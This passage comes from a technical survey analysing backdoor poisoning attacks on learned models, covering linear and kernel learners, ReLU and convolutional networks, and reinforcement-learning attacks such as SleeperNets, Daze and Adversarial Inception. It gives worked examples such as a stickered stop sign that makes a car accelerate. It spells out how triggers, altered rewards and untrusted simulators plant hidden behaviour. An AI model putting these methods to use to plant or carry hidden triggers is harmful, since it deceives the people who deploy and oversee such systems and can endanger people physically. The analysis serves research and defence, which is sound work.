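A random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given vector, which keeps $\tau$ small, but $\tau$ is multiplied by $n$. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, $\tau$ has to be about 0.094 for the bound to hold with 99 percent probability, and the poisoned example must then be about 4,700 times as long as the longest clean one. Much shorter examples worked in the experiments. On CIFAR-10, every triggered test input received the target label when the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image, although the trigger added to test inputs was about four times that length.

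The attacker needs to know $n$, $R$, $C$, $B$ and the training algorithm, but doesn't need to see any training examples. Peinemann and colleagues leave detection to future work. At the lengths in the theorem, a simple filter on input length would find the poisoned example, and a camera with a fixed range of pixel values could not record it.

These results are consistent with Manoj and Blum's count of thousands of poisoned examples, because the attacker here designs a single example for one known learner instead of marking random clean inputs.

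### An unused direction splits the fit in two

If clean inputs have no component along $x_p$, a much weaker length requirement, $r>1/\sqrt C$, is enough for the classifier, regardless of $n$. Under the same condition, Theorems 6 (classification) and 7 (regression) also show that the poisoned and unpoisoned linear models give the same output on every clean input.

To prove this, write the weights as $f=f_\perp+f_\parallel$, where $f_\parallel$ points along $x_p$ and $f_\perp$ is perpendicular to it. Their squared lengths add up to $\|f\|^2$. Clean losses depend only on $f_\perp$, and the poisoned example's loss depends only on $f_\parallel$. The training objective is therefore a sum of two separate problems:

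$$\Big[\tfrac12\|f_\perp\|^2 + C\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(f_\perp\cdot x_i,\,y_i)\Big] + \Big[\tfrac12\|f_\parallel\|^2 + C\,\ell(f_\parallel\cdot x_p,\,y_p)\Big].$$

The unpoisoned weights minimise the first bracket. They have no component along $x_p$, because such a component would increase the penalty without improving any clean prediction. Including the poisoned example in training adds only the solution of the second bracket, which does not change the output on clean inputs.

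This is a very strong form of clean preservation because it holds for the given finite training set and covers the raw outputs as well as their signs. Peinemann and colleagues checked it by adding a coordinate equal to zero to every clean input. Across 100 test inputs, the two models' outputs agreed to two decimal places.

The proof requires the poisoned example to contain only the mark, since a marked stop sign would have components in both brackets. It also requires the model to have no separate constant term, because the clean and poisoned examples would share it.

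If clean data do use the direction, the paper gives only a risk bound, adapted from Wang and colleagues. The poisoned model's clean risk is at most $1/(1-1/n)$ times its risk on the poisoned distribution. That factor is practically 1, but the theorem does not guarantee that the risk on the poisoned distribution is small. The bound also averages over training sets in which each example is poisoned with probability $1/n$, and about 37 percent of such sets contain no poison. In the experiments, clean performance sometimes dropped modestly.

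### A linear controller

Theorem 7 does not by itself guarantee a perfect backdoor in a linear controller, even though behaviour cloning with a linear policy is linear regression on a demonstrator's actions. A small example, constructed for this report, shows what is missing. Let $x_1=\pm1$ be a car's offset from the centre of its lane. The demonstrator steers back towards the centre with the action $-x_1$. The second input $x_2$ is 1 if a mark is in view and 0 otherwise, and it is 0 in all clean inputs. The attacker wants the action 1 whenever the mark is present, and poisons a share $\rho$ of the data in the standard way, with marked inputs $(\pm1,1)$ and the action label 1.

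With unlimited data, least squares minimises

$$(1-\rho)(f_1+1)^2+\rho\left[f_1^2+(f_2-1)^2\right],$$

and the solution is $f_1=-(1-\rho)$ and $f_2=1$. The table gives the resulting actions at $\rho=1\%$, along with two variants.

| Policy | $(1,0)$ | $(-1,0)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(-1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained on marked inputs, 1% of the data | −0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.99 |
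| Trained on one example of the mark alone | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Trained on marked inputs, with the extra feature $x_1x_2$ | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The triggered actions in the second row average exactly 1, but each one misses the target by 0.99. An unpoisoned policy, which ignores the mark, misses by 1 on average. Measured by the size of the miss, the attack achieves almost nothing, even though clean and triggered inputs are completely separate and the mark lies in an unused direction.

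A linear policy satisfies $f\cdot(x+\eta)=f\cdot x+f\cdot\eta$, so adding the mark $\eta$ can shift the action by a constant but can't cancel the response to the rest of the input. Making the action constant on triggered inputs would require the weight $f_1$ on that input to be zero, which would also stop the car from steering on clean inputs. Least squares fits a compromise between the clean and poisoned labels that depends on the poisoning rate.

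The compromise costs 1 percent of the clean steering response. This is usually harmless, but it need not be. If the next offset is 1.995 times the current one plus the action, the unpoisoned controller multiplies each offset by 0.995 and the poisoned one by 1.005. Over 200 steps, an offset shrinks to 37 percent under the first and grows to 270 percent under the second. (The weight $f_1$ is the same for any distribution of offsets with mean zero, if marked and unmarked inputs share it.)

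Training on the mark alone, as in Theorem 7, restores the clean actions exactly but leaves the triggered actions at 0 and 2. Peinemann and colleagues therefore let the attacker choose the strength of the mark separately for each input. For a target action $B$, their regression theorem adds $\alpha x_p$ with

$$\alpha=\frac{B-f\cdot x}{f\cdot x_p}.$$

In the example, this means a mark of strength 2 when the car is at offset 1 and no mark at offset −1. The attacker has to query the trained model for $f\cdot x$ and $f\cdot x_p$ to calculate the strength. In experiments where the attacker did not query the model, it used the correct labels in place of the model's outputs and hit the target less accurately. A sticker at a junction has one fixed strength, so the regression theorem does not apply to it.

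Classifiers avoid this problem because only the sign of the output matters. If "+1" means steer right and "−1" means steer left, the weights in the second row of the table already give a perfect backdoor, even though they barely work for continuous steering, because both triggered outputs are positive and both clean outputs have the right sign. However, the margin is only 0.01, so it would not take much noise to flip a sign.

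Adding the product $x_1x_2$ as a feature solves the problem for continuous actions too. The policy

$$-x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$$

steers normally at $x_2=0$ and returns 1 at $x_2=1$, because the product cancels the steering term. It fits all the data exactly, so least squares finds it at any poisoning rate between 0 and 1. A ReLU network can build such a cancellation without being given the product. ReLU units output $[z]_+=\max(z,0)$, and for offsets between −1 and 1, three of them suffice:

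$$[x_2]_+ + [-x_1-x_2]_+ - [x_1-x_2]_+.$$

At $x_2=1$, the second and third units are both zero. So even a tiny network can represent both behaviours. The remaining question is whether training produces them.

### The theorem for ReLU networks

Peinemann and colleagues extend the one-example attack to ReLU networks of any depth, trained on squared error by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. During training, the output at $x_p$ changes at the rate

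$$-\sum_s \left(f(x_s)-y_s\right)K(x_p,x_s),$$

where the sum runs over the training examples and $K$, the neural tangent kernel, is the inner product of the network's gradients at two inputs. The poisoned example's own term grows with the square of its length. The clean terms grow only in proportion to the length, and stay small because the directions are nearly perpendicular. A long enough example therefore pushes its own output up until it is close to the target.

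The proof requires every layer to preserve the lengths of inputs and the angles between them. Wide layers with random weights do this, provided that training changes each layer's weight matrix only slightly. The required width is on the order of $\omega^4/e^4$, where $\omega$ measures the spread of the inputs and $e$ is the tolerated error in squared length. This error must be far below the squared length of the shortest input. The data must also be scaled so that even the long poisoned example fits in a ball of radius 1. If clean inputs are then a tenth as long as the poisoned one, $e$ must be well below 0.01 and the required width is more than 40 million units, ignoring constant factors, whereas the widest layer in the experiments had 2,048.

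The stated length of the poisoned example also contains a minor mistake. The theorem guarantees an output above $1-\epsilon$. Until the output exceeds that level, the remaining error is at least $\epsilon$, but the formula uses $1-\epsilon$ for that error. The two values are equal at $\epsilon=1/2$, and half the target is enough for what follows.

To trigger the backdoor, a further theorem uses the fact that a ReLU network without constant terms is homogeneous: doubling the input doubles the output. Hence

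$$f(x+\alpha x_p)=\alpha\, f\!\left(x_p+\frac{x}{\alpha}\right).$$

For large $\alpha$, adding the clean input only slightly changes the direction of the poisoned example, whose output is positive. If outputs near $x_p$ change at most $L$ times as fast as the input, then $\alpha\ge LR/(1-\epsilon)$ makes the result non-negative, as long as $x/\alpha$ stays within the region where $L$ applies. With $L=10$, $R=1$ and $\epsilon=1/2$, this condition requires the mark to be at least 20 times as strong as the poisoned example.

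Most practical policies have constant terms or normalisation layers, either of which breaks the homogeneity. The theorem also determines only the sign of the output. If the output is a steering angle, its guaranteed lower bound grows with the strength of the mark, so the theorem does not ensure that the action stays at a fixed target. In the experiments, networks with three to five hidden layers learned the backdoor from one example, which suggests that the conditions are much stricter than necessary for classification.

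### Kernel regression

Kernel regression gives an exact formula for the effect of one poisoned example, without any requirement on its length. It is linear regression on a list of features $\phi(x)$, which may be infinite. Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, consider such a learner that fits every training example. Let $\phi_\perp(x)$ be the part of $\phi(x)$ perpendicular to the features of all clean training inputs. Adding one poisoned example $(x_p,y_p)$ changes the output at any input $x$ by

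$$\frac{\phi_\perp(x_p)\cdot\phi_\perp(x)}{\|\phi_\perp(x_p)\|^2}\,\bigl(y_p-f(x_p)\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the model before poisoning. On every clean training input $\phi_\perp$ is zero, so the output there does not change. This resembles Theorem 7, but the unused directions are now in the feature space, and the poisoned example may be an ordinary marked input. New clean inputs keep their outputs only if their features are combinations of those in the training set.

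In the controller with the feature $x_1x_2$, one example at $(1,1)$ with the action 1 is enough. The clean policy returns −1 there, so $y_p-f(x_p)=2$, and the formula adds $x_2+x_1x_2$ to the policy. The poisoned policy returns 1 at every marked offset. If the attacker instead places the example at $(-1,1)$, where the clean policy already returns 1, the policy does not change.

The formula seems to contradict the need for long examples. To first order, the influence of a poisoned example is inversely proportional to the size of its unused component, so Hayase and Oh conclude that fainter marks in training give stronger attacks. The difference lies in the penalty on large weights. For linear regression on the mark alone in an unused direction, the objective of Peinemann and colleagues with squared error gives that direction a weight proportional to

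$$\frac{r}{1+2Cr^2}.$$

This rises with the length $r$, peaks at $r = 1/\sqrt{2C}$ and then falls, like the formula of Flynn and colleagues for many poisoned examples. The penalty keeps the learner from using a large weight to fit a very faint mark. Without the penalty, the weight is proportional to $1/r$, so the faintest mark has the most influence.

How far a poisoned example's influence spreads depends on the kernel. Hayase and Oh placed clean inputs along two long parallel lines, one for each label, and a single poisoned point just off one of them. With the neural tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network, adding the trigger flipped the predicted label of every test point on that line. With a Laplace kernel, which decays with distance, it flipped only one, although the two kernels had similar clean decision boundaries. Earlier work on learners that respond locally relied on decaying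 kernels to protect clean predictions, but the neural tangent kernel grows at large distances. With this kernel, the clean training examples preserve the clean predictions, and the long-range influence of the poisoned example helps the backdoor generalize to new inputs.

The kernel only roughly approximates real networks. Hayase and Oh used a kernel computed from a trained network's weights to optimise poisoned images for a task with two CIFAR-10 classes, "truck" and "deer". They then trained an actual network on the same images.

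| Poisoned images | Attack success, kernel | Attack success, network | Attack success, network, unoptimised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |

Without any poison, the trigger gave the target label in 5.5 percent of cases. With ten poison images optimised against the infinite-width kernel, success on the real network was only 23.1 percent. This kernel is the easiest to analyse theoretically, but it was a poor guide to this network, so a proof that one example is enough to poison a kernel does not carry over to the network.

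### Networks that learn their features

A kernel fixes its features before training, while a practical network adapts them to the data, including the poisoned data. This matters for the quadratic neuron of Seddik and Seddik, whose nonlinear term can detect the trigger only to the extent that the neuron's feature direction overlaps with it. After rescaling for noise, a frozen random direction in $d$ dimensions has an average squared overlap of $1/d$ of the maximum, which is tiny for an image. When gradient descent trained the direction as well, the overlap reached 60 to 95 percent of the maximum. The main theorems assume a perfect overlap, so they don't explain how training reaches it.

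Even with perfect overlap, attack success has a ceiling below 100 percent, for the same reason that the linear controller failed. The neuron's nonlinear term responds to the mark but cannot cancel the neuron's response to the rest of the input. For a very strong trigger and a small poisoning rate, triggered outputs average −1, the target value, with a standard deviation of $S/(1+S^2)$, where $2S$ is the distance between the classes in standard deviations. At $S=1.5$, 98.5 percent of triggered inputs get the target label, and a stronger trigger does not raise that share.

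Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, analyze gradient descent from a random start. Each image is made of patches. One patch holds one of $K$ useful features of length 1, whose sign gives the label, and the others hold noise. The attacker replaces a noise patch with a trigger $v$ perpendicular to all the features and flips the label. The network applies the same filters to every patch and adds up the results, and training changes only the filters.

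Learning then resembles a race. Each feature appears in about $n/K$ of the $n$ training images, while the trigger appears in all $m$ poisoned ones. If

$$m\,\|v\|^2 \gg \frac nK,$$

the network picks up the trigger first and the features afterwards. Under further conditions, clean accuracy and attack success both approach 100 percent as the patches grow in dimension. A network trained on clean data also approaches perfect clean accuracy but hardly ever gives the target label on triggered inputs. The two networks therefore agree on nearly all clean inputs. With 10,000 images, 100 features and a trigger of length 3, the condition asks for well over 11 poisoned images.

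The theorem does not cover an attack with a single example, although one of its conditions allows a constant number of poisoned images. Its other conditions limit the number of features and the length of the trigger in terms of $\sigma_0$, the scale of the initial weights, and together imply that $m$ must be much larger than $1/\sigma_0$. That bound grows without limit because the theorem lets $\sigma_0$ shrink to zero. The theorem also requires very large patches. For 1,000 images with four patches each and ten features, each patch would have to contain far more than 25 billion numbers.

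Experiments by Li and Liu on MNIST support the idea of a race but not the condition itself. With 10,000 images, attack success settled above 95 percent after 18 epochs at a poisoning rate of 2 percent, and after 9 epochs at 10 percent. But for a fixed trigger and number of features, the condition requires $m$ to grow in proportion to $n$, and the number of poisoned images needed showed no clear growth. Among rates tested in steps of one percentage point, the lowest that gave more than 95 percent success were 4, 3, 2 and 2 percent for 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 images, which is between 160 and 200 poisoned images each time. Clean accuracy stayed above 99 percent throughout.

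## Reinforcement learning with altered rewards or altered dynamics

A behaviour-cloning learner copies the recorded action. A reinforcement learner treats the action, the reward and the next state together as evidence about how good the action is. Suppose an attacker relabels a stickered frame from "brake" to "accelerate" and the recorded reward is poor. Training then makes the policy less likely to accelerate there. The attacker has to make the target action look better than its alternatives, and the two results below do this by changing rewards or what happens next. (Other attacks also replace the recorded actions.)

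*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies poisoning without triggers. It covers finite tasks in which every policy keeps visiting every state, and a learner that maximises its average reward per step. An attacker who knows the task can always make a chosen deterministic policy optimal by changing the rewards, but changing only the transitions may not be enough. For example, if a car receives a reward of −1 whenever it accelerates and 0 otherwise, no change to the transitions makes constant acceleration optimal.

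### An altered decision process

An attacker who uses a trigger wants the learner to keep the old policy on clean states and take the target action on triggered ones. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues treat this as designing a second decision process $M'$, whose states are the clean states $S$ and their triggered versions $\delta(S)$. The next state is drawn as in the original task $M$, and the attacker then adds the trigger to it with probability $\beta$. A triggered state has the same transition probabilities as its clean version, apart from this added trigger. If every optimal policy of $M'$ takes the target action on triggered states and is optimal for $M$ on clean ones, any learner that solves $M'$ learns the behavior the attacker wants.

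### Why fixed rewards fail

*TrojDRL* and similar attacks give a reward of $c$ for the target action in a triggered state and $-c$ for any other action. Rathbun and colleagues construct one process in which these rewards fail to produce the target action and another in which they damage the clean policy. The versions of both processes given here follow their equations.

In the first process, the target action ends the episode immediately. The other action leads to a state where the car survives for ever and earns $c$ per step. If the start is triggered, the target action is worth $c$, and the other action is worth

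$$-c+\sum_{i\ge1}\gamma^i c=-c+\frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}.$$

The second amount is larger when $\gamma>2/3$. The paper gives a threshold of $1/2$ because its sum also includes a reward of $c$ for the current step. At $\gamma=0.9$, the second amount is $8c$ and the first is $c$, so the learner ignores the trigger.

In the second process, a fast route passes through one intermediate state and a slow route through two, and both end with a reward of $c$. The fast route is better in the clean task. But each intermediate state is triggered with probability $\beta$ and then gives a bonus reward of $c$, so the slow route has one more chance of a bonus and is better when $\gamma>1-\beta$.

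In both arguments, the task is chosen after the attacker has fixed $c$, so they don't rule out that some other $c$ would work. We can check this with a task whose own rewards are fixed at 1 and whose episodes are equally likely to start in either process. At $\beta=1\%$, the attacker then needs the following.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Target action is best in the first process if $c$ is above | Fast route stays best in the second process if $c$ is below |
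|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.99 | 97 | 1 |

At $\gamma=0.9$, a constant of 8 satisfies both conditions, but no constant does when $\gamma$ is about 0.93 or higher. The clean policy can still lose little value. At $\gamma=0.95$, it wrongly takes the slow route every time, which lowers the clean value at the start by 5 percent.

### Rewards that cancel the future

Fixed rewards fail because the future still counts. A triggered action has consequences that can outweigh $c$, and the prospect of triggered rewards affects earlier clean decisions. Rathbun and colleagues remove both effects with a reward that depends on the current policy. Write $V$ for the value of that policy in $M'$. The altered rewards are

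- $R(s,a,s')$, unchanged, for a step from a clean state $s$ to a clean state $s'$;
- $R(s,a,s')-\gamma V(\delta(s'))+\gamma V(s')$ for a step from a clean state $s$ to a triggered state $\delta(s')$;
- $\mathbf 1[a=a^+]-\gamma V(z)$ for a step from a triggered state to any next state $z$.

Start with a triggered state. Its value is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

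$$V(\delta(s))=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\delta(s))\sum_z T'(\delta(s),a,z)\bigl[\mathbf 1[a=a^+]-\gamma V(z)+\gamma V(z)\bigr].$$

The last two terms cancel, and the probabilities $T'$ add up to 1. What is left is Lemma 1:

$$V(\delta(s))=\pi(a^+\mid\delta(s)).$$

The value of a triggered state is simply the probability of the target action.

For a clean state, split each step according to whether the attacker marks the next state:

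$$V(s)=\sum_{a,s'}\pi(a\mid s)\,T(s,a,s')\Bigl\{(1-\beta)\bigl[R+\gamma V(s')\bigr]+\beta\bigl[R-\gamma V(\delta(s'))+\gamma V(s')+\gamma V(\delta(s'))\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

Here $R$ is short for $R(s,a,s')$. In the second bracket, the two terms with $V(\delta(s'))$ cancel, so both brackets equal $R+\gamma V(s')$ and $\beta$ drops out. The remaining equation defines the policy's value in the original task. It has only one solution, because the largest difference between any two solutions is at most $\gamma$ times itself. Every policy therefore has the same value on clean states in $M'$ as in $M$ (Lemma 2).

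A probability is at most 1, so Theorem 1 implies that a policy is optimal on the triggered states of $M'$ exactly when it always takes the target action there. Theorem 2 implies that it is optimal on the clean states of $M'$ exactly when it is optimal in $M$.

In a stop-sign example with $\gamma=0.9$ and task rewards between −1 and 1, braking leads to a state worth 8, accelerating leads to a crash worth −10, and neither action gives an immediate reward. With the sticker, the altered reward for braking is $0-7.2$, and the discounted value of the next state adds 7.2, for a total of 0. The altered reward for accelerating is $1+9=10$, and the discounted value of the crash subtracts 9, for a total of 1. Accelerating now has the higher total, although the car still crashes. Under a policy that brakes at the plain sign and accelerates at the stickered one, the plain sign has a value of 7.2 and the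 stickered sign a value of 1. The attacker therefore adds $0.9\times6.2=5.58$ to the reward on the step before a stickered sign, so that arriving there is no worse than arriving at a plain one.

A reward of 10 stands out in a task whose rewards never exceed 1, and the correction for the future in such a task can reach $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at $\gamma=0.99$. Rathbun and colleagues call this growth the main limitation of their attack. If the victim clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1, the cancellation fails, and braking at the stickered sign is worth 6.2 while accelerating is worth −8. In their later work on *Adversarial Inception* attacks, Rathbun and colleagues report that earlier attacks fail under such limits.

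### From the formula to an algorithm

The attacker doesn't know $V$, so SleeperNets estimates it after an episode ends, using the rewards that followed randomly chosen steps. It then adds the mark to those steps and changes their rewards before the learner updates its policy. This requires control over the training process. It also departs from $M'$ in one respect, because the agent chose the recorded actions in response to clean frames. If the agent never accelerates at a plain stop sign, the poisoned data penalize other actions at a stickered sign but contain no example of accelerating there.

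The practical version gives rewards of $\pm c$ instead of 1 and 0, and a factor $\alpha$ sets how much of the future return it cancels after a triggered action. Rathbun and colleagues tested it on six tasks against PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With the best settings for each task, attack success was 100 percent on all six, and the policies' return was at least 96.5 percent of the unpoisoned return. At the same poisoning budgets, the fixed rewards of *TrojDRL* gave between 57.2 and 99.8 percent success. BadRL, another fixed-reward attack, which poisons only states where the target action would do the most harm, ranged from 0.2 to 99.3 percent. In the car-racing task, with the larger of two values of $c$, success rose with the amount of cancellation, from 22.3 percent at $\alpha=0$ to 73.7 percent at $\alpha=0.5$ and 100 percent at $\alpha=1$.

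The theorems hold at every positive poisoning rate because they describe the optimal policy and not the data needed to find it. On a motorway-merging task, attack success was 95.1 percent at a poisoning rate of 0.25 percent but only 1.1 percent at 0.1 percent.

### Altered dynamics without access to rewards

Many robotics simulators take an action and return the next state, while the victim computes the reward separately, so a dishonest simulator developer can neither see nor change rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* presents Daze, an attack for this case that punishes the agent by taking away its control.

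When the agent takes the target action in a triggered state, the simulator ignores that action and lets the agent act as it would have in the clean state. When the agent takes any other action, the simulator executes random actions for a while. A second mark distinguishes the states during this time from clean and triggered ones. All movements follow the original physics, and the victim's own reward function assigns their rewards.

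When the policy chooses "accelerate" at a stickered stop sign during training, the car never accelerates. The policy learns that the choice is harmless, and the car first accelerates at such a sign after deployment. SleeperNets instead leaves the crash caused by accelerating in the training data and compensates for it through the reward.

This works only if random driving is worse than good driving. The paper calls a policy reasonable if, in every state, following it does better than taking one uniformly random action and then following it. It assumes that for every unreasonable policy, some reasonable policy has higher value in every state. Read literally, this excludes most tasks. If all actions are equivalent in even one state, no policy is reasonable. And a policy that drives at random for the first second and perfectly afterwards is unreasonable, but no other policy can beat it in the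 later states. The paper acknowledges the problem of equivalent actions and argues that the results should still hold as long as the agent can reach states where random actions hurt performance.

A weaker condition is enough for a direct proof. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best achievable value in the original task, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the value of taking action $a$ and behaving optimally afterwards. Assume that in every clean state

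$$V^*(s)>\frac1{|A|}\sum_a Q^*(s,a).$$

The simulator only executes actions of the original task, so no policy can earn more than $V^*(s)$ from $s$ or $\delta(s)$. The target action in $\delta(s)$ achieves $V^*(s)$, because the agent can then act optimally as if there had been no mark. Any other action leads to a random one, which is worth at most the right-hand side. So an optimal policy always takes the target action on triggered states, which is the paper's Theorem 1. Such a policy never loses control of its actions, so it earns the same from every clean state as it would in the original task. It must therefore be optimal in the original task too, which is Theorem 2. The published proof reaches the same conclusions through an intermediate process in which the punished agent keeps its own actions.

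The implementation differs slightly from the process in the theorems. After the target action, it returns the clean version of the same state, which takes one time step. If that step gives zero reward, the target action has value $\gamma V^*(s)$ instead of $V^*(s)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and positive values, the attack then works only if losing control reduces the value by more than 1 percent.

### Tests of Daze in simulation and on robots

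The simulated tests with continuous actions used three standard control tasks at a poisoning rate of 1 percent, with an extra number in the input as the trigger. An attack counted as successful if every component of the action came within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1. Daze succeeded in 92.4 to 98.5 percent of cases, and the poisoned policies' average returns were close to or higher than those of unpoisoned policies. A version of SleeperNets adapted to continuous actions succeeded in at most 7.5 percent, although it could read and change rewards. On four Atari games at a poisoning rate of 0.3 percent, Daze succeeded in 97.6 to 99.9 percent of cases, while SleeperNets reached 100 percent on each.

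In practice, the attack's success depends on how long the loss of control lasts, although by the theorem even a brief one should be enough. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the success rate was 40 percent with the shortest punishment tested and 96 percent with one 16 times as long. Raising the poisoning rate did not reliably help. At one intermediate length, an increase from 0.5 to 2 percent lowered the success rate from 89 to 55 percent.

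The researchers also moved two poisoned policies from simulation to real robots with depth cameras. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging in front of the robot. In one task, a small wheeled robot had to let another robot pass before crossing an intersection. It waited when there was no foam, but with the foam in view it began to stop, then drove on and hit the other robot. In the other task, a robot carrying a ball on a plate turned sharply left when the foam was in view and dropped the ball. The researchers demonstrated this in only a few runs and report no success rate for the physical robots.

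### When clean and triggered states overlap

Both proofs assume that triggered states never occur in the clean task, and the experiments were often set up to guarantee this. In one robot task, the trigger was a set of distance readings that implied four nearby vases, but the task contained only one.

Without separation, the same state would need two different rewards or two different sets of transitions. Suppose some plain-task stop signs carry the sticker by chance, and a share $w$ of all visits to such a sign are poisoned. In the SleeperNets example, accelerating gains 1 on poisoned visits and loses $7.2+9=16.2$ on clean ones. With the values of all other states held fixed, the learner prefers to accelerate when

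$$w>\frac{16.2}{1+16.2}\approx0.94.$$

In behaviour cloning with a consistent demonstrator, the threshold was one half regardless of the actions' consequences. In reinforcement learning, a dangerous target action needs a larger share of poisoned visits unless the attacker assigns it a larger reward. Rewards of $\pm10$ lower the threshold to about 0.45. Daze's punishment cannot be increased in this way, because it can reduce the return by no more than the task allows. If losing control at the sign reduces the return exactly as much as accelerating there, the threshold is again one half.

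### When the mark hides part of the state

The proofs also assume that the trigger function is invertible, so each triggered state comes from exactly one clean state. A sticker on the camera lens could break this assumption by hiding whether the sign ahead is a stop sign or a give-way sign. The formula for $M'$ then no longer determines where the car goes next, and the sum over triggered states in Lemma 2 no longer matches the sum over clean ones.

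This assumption is the easiest to remove. The attacker sees the clean state before adding the mark, as Rathbun and colleagues point out, so it never has to compute an inverse. One can therefore define the process on pairs of a clean state and a flag for whether it is marked, and let the policy see only the resulting image. Both cancellations then work for each pair separately. In Daze, too, the target action is best for every clean state that could have produced the image, so it remains best when the agent can't tell those states apart.

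### When the learner does not reach an optimum

The theorems describe optimal policies, and deep reinforcement learning gives no general guarantee of finding one. By Lemma 1 of SleeperNets, a policy whose value in a triggered state is within 0.05 of the optimum still takes the target action there with probability at least 0.95. For Daze, the maximum probability of missing the target action is the shortfall divided by the value lost when the agent loses control in that state. If that loss is only 0.1, a policy that falls short by 0.05 can miss the target action half the time.

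This reasoning requires near-optimal value in the triggered states themselves, not just a high return from the start of an episode. By Lemma 2, the value of a clean starting state in the SleeperNets process doesn't depend on what the policy does in triggered states, so a policy that ignores every trigger can still have the best possible return. Rathbun and colleagues argue that a learner that maximises overall return must satisfy both theorems, but this holds only if the learner optimises state by state. Algorithms such as PPO do compare actions within the states they visit, but few of those states are triggered. If the average shortfall over all visited states is 0.005 and 0.5 percent of them are triggered, the policy could miss the target action in every triggered state.

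To allow for imperfect learning, Rakhsha and colleagues require the target policy to earn at least $\epsilon$ more average reward per step than every other deterministic policy. They consider learners whose regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy, grows more slowly than the number of steps. Each deviation from the target policy then loses at least $\epsilon$ in reward in the long run, so deviations become a vanishing share of all steps. At a fixed poisoning rate, they would also become a vanishing share of the triggered steps. But such regret bounds apply to fixed processes, and the SleeperNets rewards change whenever the policy does. A version of Daze that returns the clean state after the target action and ends each punishment at random would be a fixed process, so it is a better candidate for such a proof.

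Both papers also assume, as the cloning analysis did for the unrestricted learner, that the policy's actions on clean states do not constrain its actions on triggered states. The linear steering policy that could not cancel its response to the lane offset would have the same problem here, because changing the rewards does not enlarge the policy class.

### Equal value, different clean actions

Theorem 2 in both papers guarantees an optimal policy on clean states. That policy can still differ from the one that training without poison would have produced where actions are equally good, as at the fork with two equally fast roads. If each clean state has a single best action, the theorem also determines the actions on clean states. For a nearly optimal policy, the probability of choosing a different action is at most the policy's shortfall in value divided by the gap in value between the best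 and second-best actions, so the bound is weak where the gap is tiny.

Lemma 2 shows that poisoning in the exact SleeperNets process leaves the value of every policy on clean states unchanged, so it creates no preference between two policies that are equally good on those states. Poisoning can still affect which one a trained network learns, because that depends on the network's starting weights and training data, and poisoning changes the data.

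## Reinforcement learning with altered recorded actions

SleeperNets makes the target action look good by changing rewards, sometimes to values the task could never produce. A victim can catch such an attack by simply flagging every reward outside the task's natural range. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where natural rewards lie between 0 and 1, Rathbun and colleagues found that SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. Their paper *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* therefore requires every altered reward to stay between the lowest natural reward $L$ and the highest natural reward $U$. Rewards within this range can be too weak to make the target action optimal, so their attack also changes the recorded actions. Their theorems are the closest in the published work on reinforcement learning to the case of poisoned action labels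 in behaviour cloning.

### Forcing an action and recording an action

The paper's motivating example resembles the process in which fixed rewards failed. The target action ends the episode, here without a reward, and the other action leads to a state "Prosper" that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The other action is therefore worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 9 at $\gamma=0.9$.

If the start state carries the trigger and rewards must stay within their natural range, the strongest attack gives a reward of 1 for the target action and 0 for the other. The target action is then worth 1 and the other action is still worth 9, so the trigger does not change the learned policy. The attack fails in this way whenever $\gamma$ is above one half.

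During training, TrojDRL also sometimes replaces the agent's chosen action with the target action in triggered states. The target action then occurs more often, but the episode still ends every time, so the action's value stays at 1.

In Rathbun and colleagues' attack, the agent acts freely and the attacker edits the recording afterwards. When the agent has taken the other action and reached Prosper, the attacker adds the mark to the stored start state, replaces the real action with the target action and sets the reward to 1. In the edited data, the target action leads to Prosper.

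| Attack on the triggered start state, $\gamma=0.9$ | Value of the target action | Value of the other action |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards altered within the range | 1 | 9 |
| The same, with the target action forced during training | 1 | 9 |
| Target action recorded where the agent took the other one | $1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)=10$ | 9 |

Once deployed, the policy takes the target action at the marked start state and the episode ends at once.

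### A precedent without triggers

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, had already studied attacks without a trigger when rewards are bounded. Their attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy in every state and may interfere only when the learner departs from it. They prove that an attack can fail if it changes only the rewards or only the executed actions.

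The counterexample has two states and episodes of two steps. Staying in the first state earns 0.25, staying in the second earns 0.6, and switching from either state earns 1. The target policy always stays, which earns 0.5 from the first state. If the attacker only removes the reward for switching, a learner that switches once and then stays earns 0.6, more than the target policy. If the attacker instead executes "stay" whenever the learner chooses "switch", both choices earn 0.5, so the learner has no reason to prefer the target policy. Doing both works because switching then appears to earn nothing and leave the learner in the first state, so switching once and then staying earns only 0.25.

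The impossibility holds only because the attacker may not interfere with the target action. An attacker who could also raise the reward for staying to 1 would succeed here by changing rewards alone. The restriction keeps the number of interventions low. If a learner's regret over $T$ episodes grows like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, the number of interventions the combined attack needs grows at the same rate.

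Both attacks pair a recorded action with the outcome of a different action. Rangi and colleagues change only the executed action, while Rathbun and colleagues change only the learner's record of its choice.

### The altered process

The theorems again concern an altered process $M'$, with the same random marking as in SleeperNets and unchanged rewards between clean states. In a triggered state $\delta(s)$, a non-target action has the same consequences as in the clean state $s$. If the agent takes the target action, the process executes

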